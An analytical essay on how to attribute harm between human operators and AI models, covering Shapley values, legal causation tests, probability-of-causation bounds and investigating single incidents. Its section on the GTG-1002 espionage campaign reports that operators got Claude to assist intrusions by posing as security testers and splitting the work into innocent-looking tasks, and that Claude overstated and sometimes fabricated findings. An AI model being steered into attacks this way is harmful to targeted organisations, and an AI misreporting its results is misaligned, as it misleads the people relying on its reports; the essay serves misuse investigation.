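The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint result despite the interaction. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, credits each with the increase they bring and averages over every possible order. With two contributors there are only two orders:

| | Hard task: operator | Hard task: model | Easy task: operator | Easy task: model |
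|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator arrives first | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Model arrives first | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The credits now add up to 0.60 on the hard task and 0.92 on the easy one. The method avoids the double counting because it credits whichever party is added first with only its solo result.

Its appeal comes from a uniqueness theorem. *Advances in Value Theory* lists the four standard axioms:

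- Efficiency: the credits add up to the joint result.
- Symmetry: interchangeable contributors receive equal credit.
- Additivity: the credit for two combined problems is the sum of the credits for each.
- Null player: someone who never adds anything receives nothing.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, because its efficiency axiom also covers the null player. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms.

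With two contributors, the proof treats the hard task as the sum of three imaginary problems. The first is worth 0.10 whenever the operator is present, the second 0.05 whenever the model is present, and the third 0.45 only when both are. The model adds nothing to the first problem, so the operator receives the whole 0.10, and by the same reasoning the model receives the 0.05. The two are interchangeable in the third problem, so each receives half of 0.45, or 0.225. The totals are 0.325 for the operator and 0.275 for the model. On the easy task, the interaction is −0.88, so each contributor's solo 0.90 falls by 0.44 to 0.46.

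A trial can estimate 0.10, 0.05 and 0.45, but no observation shows that the 0.45 should be split in half. The equal split is a convention that enters the proof through the symmetry axiom. Defenders have a good argument that an equal split is fair when there is no reason to favour either contributor, but the lack of such a reason is not evidence that the causal contributions were equal.

Other weights are possible. In *How to Share Joint Liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2024) apply weighted Shapley values to damage that several wrongdoers cause together. They call a division of liability acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, and show that a division is acceptable exactly when some set of weights produces it. On the hard task, the operator's credit can range from 0.10 to 0.55 for the same observations, depending on the weights.

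The credits also depend on how we count contributors. Suppose a task succeeds 60% of the time when an operator and a model work together, and never otherwise. Each receives a credit of 0.30. If we count the operator as two people, both necessary, the two people and the model each receive 0.20, so the human total rises from 0.30 to 0.40 although the work is the same.

The model's credit also depends on the choice of baseline. If the control arm on the hard task could use a rival's model and succeeded 40% of the time, with the joint rate still at 60%, the new model's credit would fall from 0.275 to 0.125. Uplift depends on the baseline too, so this isn't a defect in itself, but it means that "46% of the result came from the model" (0.275/0.60) is not a fact about the output alone.

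Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) take a more favourable view of the method in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*. They use it to train AI agents by rewarding the individual actions that led to success. They call the resulting credits causal because the credits meet four requirements: actions that aren't causes get no credit, actions that are causes get some, and credit depends in sensible ways on the size of the effect and on how probable the baseline alternatives were. These requirements exclude many bad rules for assigning credit. However, the credit still depends on which alternative actions are used for comparison, and the paper offers several choices, including random actions and the agent's usual behaviour. In training, a choice can be justified by showing that it helps agents learn faster, but people investigating harm need an independent reason for making the same choice.

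Doron-Arad and Mossel consider additivity harder to defend than efficiency or the null-player axiom, because the value of one result may depend on another. In a harmful project, for example, a production method and a means of delivery may each be useless without the other. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that without additivity, or a weaker condition they call submodularity, other rules become possible, including some that take account of alternative routes to the result.

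The objection is therefore valid against presenting Shapley values as measured causal shares, but not against using them as a sharing rule. If two companies have agreed to split the cost of repairing some damage, they need figures that add up to the bill, and a rule with published axioms is better than haggling.

### How the law assigns responsibility without shares

Courts often begin with the *but-for test*, which a contributor passes if the outcome would not have occurred without that contributor. In most successes on the hard task, both the operator and the model pass. When either contribution alone would have been enough, which is called overdetermination, neither contributor passes. Suppose two negligent campers each start a fire, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge that either would have destroyed alone. Each camper can truthfully say that the lodge would have burned anyway. Ferey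 and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, observe that letting both go free offends common sense and the principles of justice.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the *NESS test* for such cases, notably in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning conditions that were actually present and together were enough to produce the outcome. The first fire, the dry forest and the wind form such a set, and the forest and wind alone would not be enough. The same holds for the second fire, so both fires are causes. Fumerton and Kress report in *Causation and the Law* (2001) that most scholars see the test as an improvement on the classic account by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

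The test also covers contributors who are neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose three people lean on a parked car and it rolls away, when any two of them would have been enough. No one person was necessary, and none could have moved the car alone. But each was necessary to a pair that was sufficient, so all three are causes. The same reasoning applies when an operator combines partial answers from three models and any two would have been enough.

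The words "actually present" are essential in cases of pre-emption. A sufficient set can include the model's text but not the plan the specialist could have written, because the specialist never wrote it. The specialist is still a cause of the harm, having requested the text and acted on it. To apply the test here, an investigator has to establish what happened step by step, and success rates from a trial are of little help.

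An absence can also be a cause. Wright, in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, explains that an absence usually contributes to a result by causing the failure of a process that would have prevented it. A developer's omission of a safety filter could be a cause in this sense if the filter would have stopped the operator.

The NESS test gives only a yes or no answer, and many factors pass it. The electricity that ran the operator's computer is as much a necessary element as the model. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, therefore insist on separating causation, which is a matter of fact, from responsibility, which also depends on legal and moral principles. A court asks whose conduct was wrongful, and whether the harm followed from the risk that made the conduct wrongful. Since a court can't hold a model liable, the other potentially liable party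 besides the operator would normally be the developer.

When the harm is indivisible, courts can hold wrongdoers responsible without calculating what fraction each caused. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can recover the full loss from any one of them. If the damage is $1 million and the operator has no money, a developer whose wrongful conduct was also a cause may have to pay all of it. The rule keeps the victim from bearing the loss because the causes are hard to separate or one wrongdoer can't pay, and it doesn't imply that the developer caused all of the harm.

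Courts set shares when the party who paid seeks contributions from the others. The *Principles of European Tort Law*, a model set of rules by legal scholars, presume equal shares when it is certain that no one party caused all of the damage or any identifiable part of it. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, first apportions damage by causation where it can and then by responsibility. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that a weighted Shapley value is the mathematical counterpart of this two-step process. The first step uses quantities like those measured in an uplift trial, and the second adds judgements about conduct.

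A counterfactual baseline also matters when deciding responsibility. Wright and Puppe describe a "no worse off" limitation, which can apply when the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway because of something for which nobody was legally responsible. The limitation might apply to a developer if the operator would otherwise have found the same instructions in a library, but might not if the operator would have used another company's recklessly released model. An average uplift near zero is weak evidence for applying the limitation in either situation, because the injury must have been almost certain in the particular case.

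### Which approach suits which purpose

The case against dividing a joint result is strongest in decisions about release and safeguards, where using a Shapley value instead of uplift can mislead. On the easy task, the model's Shapley value is 0.46, but withholding the model from those operators would lower their success rate by only 0.02. On the hard task, its Shapley value is 0.275, but withholding it would lower the rate by 0.50. A developer who ranked the tasks by Shapley value would prioritize safeguards for the easy task, even though the model provides far more uplift on the hard one.

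Shapley values make more sense when somebody has to divide a fixed sum. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that both the NESS test and the Shapley value give potential wrongdoers the right incentives, because the victim receives full compensation either way. It favors the Shapley value over the NESS test partly for its axioms and partly because it can handle losses of different sizes. That conclusion is about people who might injure someone and doesn't carry over to every use of credit. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that when a creator can choose how to produce a result, rules that satisfy their fairness conditions can give her the most credit for the least valuable option.

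For assigning blame, the legal approach has the advantage of separating causation from wrongdoing. An operator who deliberately causes harm doesn't become half as guilty because a model supplied half of the plan. Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also criticise Shapley-based blame because people who contribute more to a shared task can receive more blame than seems fair.

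Their alternative compares the outcome with what a human-only system would have produced. If the human alone would have avoided a bad outcome, responsibility falls on the AI and on whoever designed its mechanism for requesting human help. This is reasonable for their case study of essay grading, in which everyone wants the right mark. In a misuse case, however, the rule would excuse an attacker because the attacker couldn't have succeeded without the model. The rule suits honest mistakes, and using it to judge deliberate harm would require an additional principle about intent.

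Researchers can serve all of these purposes by publishing the success rates for the operator alone, the model alone and both together. Anyone who needs to divide the result can then apply a rule and defend its weights. If a paper reports only that "the model contributed 46%", readers can't recover the rates or tell whether withholding the model would have prevented most of the harm or almost none of it.

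## Judging one incident that had no control arm

Someone investigating a real incident has one operator, one output and perhaps the session logs. There was no control arm, so nothing directly shows what would have happened without the model. A trial with similar people may exist, but it estimates an average, and the investigator has to judge a single case.

### From an average to a single case

The *probability of causation* in effect attaches a probability to the but-for test. For an operator who used the model and succeeded, it is the probability that the same operator would have failed without the model. In a large group of assisted successes, it is the fraction that would have failed unaided. Tian and Pearl (2013) call it the probability of necessity in *Probabilities of Causation*.

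As the aspirin example showed, even a perfect trial usually sets only limits on this probability. If p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it, then random assignment gives

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of causation ≤ (1 − p₀) / p₁

The lower limit is 0 if the model reduces success, and the upper limit is 1 if the formula gives a higher value. Tian and Pearl show that narrowing these limits requires further data or assumptions.

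In the Active Site trial, 68.8% of novices succeeded at cell culture with models and 55.3% without. If those rates are exact, 688 of 1,000 such people would succeed with models and 553 without. At least 135 (688 − 553) of the assisted successes needed the models, because only 553 people would have succeeded alone. At most 447 needed them, because only 447 people would have failed alone. The probability of causation is therefore between about 20% (135/688) and 65% (447/688).

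It is exactly 20% if the models never made anyone fail who would have succeeded alone, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. The assumption is doubtful here, since the models in that trial often gave wrong advice. Researchers can test it, though not prove it, by letting people from the same population choose whether to use a model. If the assumption holds, this group's success rate must fall between the rates of the two arms. A rate outside that range means the models made some people fail or the group came from a different population.

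The rates are not exact, and *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out that the limits also have statistical uncertainty. With 77 people in one arm and 76 in the other, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 38% for the lower limit and from about 49% to 87% for the upper limit.

Courts have often treated a doubling of risk as enough to establish a cause "on the balance of probabilities", because a ratio above 2 puts the lower limit above 50%. A ratio below 2 doesn't establish the opposite. The ratio for cell culture is only 1.24, yet the probability of causation could still be 65%. The limits can be tight or useless, depending on the two rates:

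| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 20% to 65% |
| Novices, all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0% to 100% |
| Hypothetical hard task | 10% | 60% | 83% to 100% |
| Hypothetical specialists | 90% | 95% | 5% to 11% |

The null result on the three core tasks doesn't rule out that a particular person who completed all three with a model would certainly have failed without it. For the specialists, the baseline was high enough to nearly settle whether a successful individual needed the model, since at least 89% of those who succeeded with it would have succeeded anyway.

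Knowing more about the operator can narrow the limits, as Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, shows for characteristics that the researchers measured. In the running example, the limits were 40% and 100%. Suppose half of the operators are trained, and that training explains much of the difference in results:

| Operators | Without the model | With the model | Probability of causation |
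|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 60% | 70% | 14% to 57% |
| Untrained | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| All | 30% | 50% | 40% to 100% |

An investigator can conclude that the model was necessary if they know that the offender had no training, but not if they know only that the offender belonged to the mixed population. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the limits differently, using partial knowledge of how the variables affect each other to rule out some possibilities.

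### Applying the limits to a real offender

*Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) sets two conditions for applying these limits to one person. The investigator must have data on people they can regard as similar to that person, and there must be no confounding, meaning that whether someone had the exposure is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment guarantees the second condition for the participants in a trial, but an offender chose to use the model, so that condition may not hold.

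An offender's choice to use a model is evidence about the offender. Dawid and colleagues give the example of Ann, who takes an aspirin for her headache. An onlooker may infer that the headache is unusually bad, so Ann's chances of recovery are probably worse than those of the people in the aspirin trial. Similarly, the model is more likely to have been necessary if the offender turned to it because they were stuck, and less likely if they are a skilled enthusiast who uses models for everything.

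Tian and Pearl's method can still set limits if there are also data on people who chose for themselves whether to use the model. Suppose that 60 of 100 similar operators choose to use it and 36 of them succeed, while 4 of the other 40 succeed. If these success rates of 60% and 10% came from a trial, at least 83% of the assisted successes would have needed the model. Now suppose a real trial shows that 30% of such operators succeed without it. Then 30 of the 100 would have succeeded unaided, and since only 4 of those are non-users, the other 26 are users. At least 10 of the 36 assisted successes (28%) therefore needed the model. Only 24 users failed, so at least 2 of the 26 are among the successes, and at most 34 successes (94%) needed it.

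Investigators will rarely have such data for harmful tasks, because many failed attempts never come to light. They usually have to argue, from what they know about the offender, that the choice to use a model adds little information, or else say that the trial's limits may not apply.

The task, tools, time and model also have to match. The 20% to 65% range for cell culture is poor evidence about someone who had to find their own equipment, and it is no evidence about a computer intrusion.

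As in a trial, the investigator has to specify which other tools the operator would have had without the model. Whether the model was necessary also depends on the deadline. If a specialist needs ten days alone and six with a model, the model is necessary for finishing by day seven but not by day fourteen.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators built a framework that divided the work among several instances of Anthropic's model, Claude. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and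 were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting a network to breaking in, the use of stolen logins, and the final choice of data to take. In one of the report's examples, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

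Security researchers outside the company questioned how independently the model had worked. They also criticised the report for leaving out the technical indicators, such as network addresses, that would have let other defenders check the account. Anthropic says it based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it doesn't explain how it turned these into a percentage. The pace, at times several operations per second, is good evidence that nobody was typing each instruction. It doesn't show how much of the direction came from the model, because the group's own software kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

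The percentage also depends on the unit. In the report's two detailed examples, the model accounted for between 86% and 99% of the working time but none of the approvals at the main decision points. Useless work also raises the model's share. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained logins that didn't work. If a model takes 90 actions and a person takes 10, the model's share is 90%. Another 100 actions by the model that achieve nothing would raise its share to 95%.

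None of these shares is uplift, because each describes only what happened with the model. Suppose the campaign produced five intrusions. If the group would have assigned more staff without the model and achieved the same five, the model saved labour but added no intrusions. If the group would have managed only one, the model added four. The model could have done 85% of the work in either case. The first case is plausible, since Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and says the group relied overwhelmingly on standard, openly available tools.

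Anthropic's later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) comes closer to addressing the counterfactual question. It defines uplift as how much more harm actors caused with AI than they would have without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. It also treats autonomy and harm separately, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases. For the cyber cases, however, the baseline is mostly expert judgement. For example, Anthropic says that campaigns now run by individuals would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, and the investigators' judgement deserves some weight, but the report doesn't compare the campaigns with a matched set of earlier ones.

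Several kinds of evidence would provide a better baseline for GTG-1002:

- **The group's earlier campaigns.** Investigators could compare the number of targets, the staff involved and the time from first access to theft. The group may have improved for other reasons in the meantime.
- **Similar groups that didn't use a model.** If GTG-1002 went from 10 targets a month to 30 while comparable groups went from 10 to 15, the model's estimated effect is 15 targets a month, not 20. This assumes that GTG-1002 would otherwise have followed the same trend.
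- **What happened after Anthropic banned the accounts.** A lasting fall in activity would suggest that the group depended on Claude. But the group might also have gone quiet because someone had discovered it, and a quick recovery might mean only that it had switched to another model.
- **A trial on replica networks.** Researchers could give professional security testers the same tools and randomly assign half of them a model. This is the only option with a true control arm, though the testers may differ from the attackers.

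Anthropic cannot collect most of this information alone, because it sees only how people use its own models. Victims, governments and rival developers hold much of the rest.

### What a record of the collaboration can establish

If the session logs survive, an investigator can trace how the output came about. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called CoTrace. It uses a language model to break each goal in a conversation into small, checkable requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. It then identifies who introduced or changed each requirement, and whether something the other party had said prompted it. It adds up each party's influence on the requirements, separating how much they shaped the goals from how much they carried out the work.

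Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Models did 96% to 99% of the execution but only 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping. Models rarely set the overall aim, but they created 47% of the specific requirements in data analysis, 38% in planning and 33% in academic writing. A single percentage for "the model's contribution" would hide these differences.

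People also misjudged their own part. Ten participants planned a trip with a model and rated each side's contribution on a scale of 1 to 5, before and after seeing the analysis. Afterwards they rated their own share of the execution 1.8 points lower on average, and the model's half a point higher. Nine of the ten said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. The sample was small, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers on the screen may have swayed the participants. Still, an investigator shouldn't rely on even an honest operator's account of who did what.

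The AI's share of the goal-shaping measures uplift no better than its share of the execution. In simulated conversations, vaguer instructions raised the assistant's share of the requirements from 31% to 70%, even though the simulated user could do exactly as much alone as before. The number of requirements created in a session was also almost uncorrelated with the quality of the result.

Misuse creates another problem for tracing. CoTrace works from goals that appear in the conversation, but the operators in the GTG-1002 campaign hid their goals by giving the model a false story and tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. A trace of those sessions might record a routine security test. The plan connecting the tasks was in the operators' heads and their software, so investigators would need that software, the operators' messages to each other and records from other tools.

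Traces can often rule out the model as a cause. If the plan was finished before the first session, the model was not necessary for it. If the operator ignored the model's advice on a step, that advice did not produce the result. Showing that the model *was* necessary is harder. An operator who failed at one step for three weeks and solved it within an hour of the model's answer probably needed help, but might have found the same answer elsewhere in the fourth week. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* similarly shows mathematically that evidence about the steps between a cause and an outcome may only modestly narrow the bounds on the probability of causation, even under ideal conditions.

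A trace also does not establish who is accountable. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review logs of how students had used a model for an assignment. Both reviewers saw broadly the same pattern of use, but for one student, the first gave a mark of 0 and the second left the original 100 unchanged.

Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that such disagreements are about norms and obligations, so more detailed records won't resolve them. In one of Ye's examples, an academic reviewer submits criticisms that a model wrote. A trace can show where the criticisms came from, but not whether the reviewer understood them, agreed with them and could defend them. Ye proposes that institutions identify the decisions for which a person must be able to do all three.

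Ye's main examples are peer reviewers and journalists, whose professional duties determine which judgements they must make themselves. Attackers have no such role, but the focus on decisions still applies well to them. A GTG-1002 operator who spent five minutes approving a break-in was responsible for it, even if the model had spent four hours preparing it. Whether Anthropic also bears some responsibility depends on what safeguards it owed to others, which no trace of the sessions can show.

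### Replaying the session without the model

An investigator could also *replay* the session from its log, removing the model's turns or replacing them with search results, an older model's replies or a refusal, to see whether the operator still succeeds.

Replaying the operator's messages to an older model works if the later messages didn't depend on the original model's replies. Suppose the operator sent 20 questions from a list written in advance. The investigator can put the same questions to the older model and have experts judge whether its answers would have served the operator as well.

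In most sessions the operator reacts to what the model says. If the model proposes a plan and the operator asks about its third step, deleting the plan leaves a question the operator would not have asked without it. In a session with ten exchanges, nine of the operator's messages follow a reply from the model. If each has an 80% chance of staying the same when the model's replies are replaced, all nine stay the same only about 13% of the time (0.8⁹).

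Keeping the operator's messages fixed can bias the result in either direction. It overstates the model's contribution when the operator would have filled the gap by searching the web, asking a colleague or opening a different chatbot. It understates the contribution when a later message repeats something the operator learned from a deleted reply, because the "unaided" session then still includes some of the model's help.

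Researchers who train AI agents have a way around this. In Li and colleagues' method, a simulation keeps an agent's recorded action as long as the situation matches the record. Once the situation differs, the simulation draws a new action from the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The researchers can do this because the policy is a program they can run again, but no such program exists for a human operator.

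A language model could simulate the operator, as Kim and colleagues used models to simulate users. But the simulated operator would bring a language model's knowledge into the condition that is supposed to exclude it, so it might solve the problem that had stopped the real person.

A better substitute is to have other people take over the task at the point where the record stops being usable. Researchers recruit people with a background similar to the operator's, give them a harmless version of the task and everything the operator had at that point, and randomly assign half of them to continue with the model and the rest without it. If 15 of 20 finish with the model and 5 of 20 finish without it, the probability of causation from that point on is between 67% and 100%, again taking the rates as exact. With only 20 people per group, the true lower limit could be far below 67%. The result also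 describes people who resemble the operator, so it applies to the operator only if the conditions for applying a trial to an individual hold.

### An order of work

An investigator can do the cheap and decisive checks first, and pay for new experiments only if the answer still matters:

1. **Write down the question.** Specify the outcome, the deadline and what the operator would have had instead of the model. "Would this person have finished a working plan by June with web search and the public models of the time?" is a question that evidence can address.
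2. **Secure the records.** Save the full logs, the model's version and settings, dated drafts, search histories and records from other AI tools. Note what is missing, because a developer's logs cover only its own models.
3. **Build a timeline and try to rule the model out.** Check whether the output existed before the first session, and whether the operator used what the model supplied.
4. **Find the steps on which success depended.** For each one that the model supplied, check whether the operator could have got the same help elsewhere at the time. Put harmless equivalents of the questions to the tools then available.
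5. **Assess what the operator could do alone.** Look at training, earlier projects, failed attempts, money and colleagues. For an organised group, compare its earlier campaigns and those of similar groups.
6. **Look for a trial that matches.** Compare its participants, task, tools and model with the case. If they are close enough, calculate the limits on the probability of causation and include the sampling error. If they are not, give no percentage.
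7. **Consider a new experiment.** Recruiting people to continue from the decisive step is expensive, and worth doing only if the result could change a legal or safety decision.
8. **Report the findings separately.** State what the model did, what would probably have happened without it, and which people made the decisions. For GTG-1002, the published evidence supports saying that the model did most of the tactical work and that people chose the targets and approved each major escalation. It doesn't support any figure for how many of the intrusions the group would have achieved without the model.
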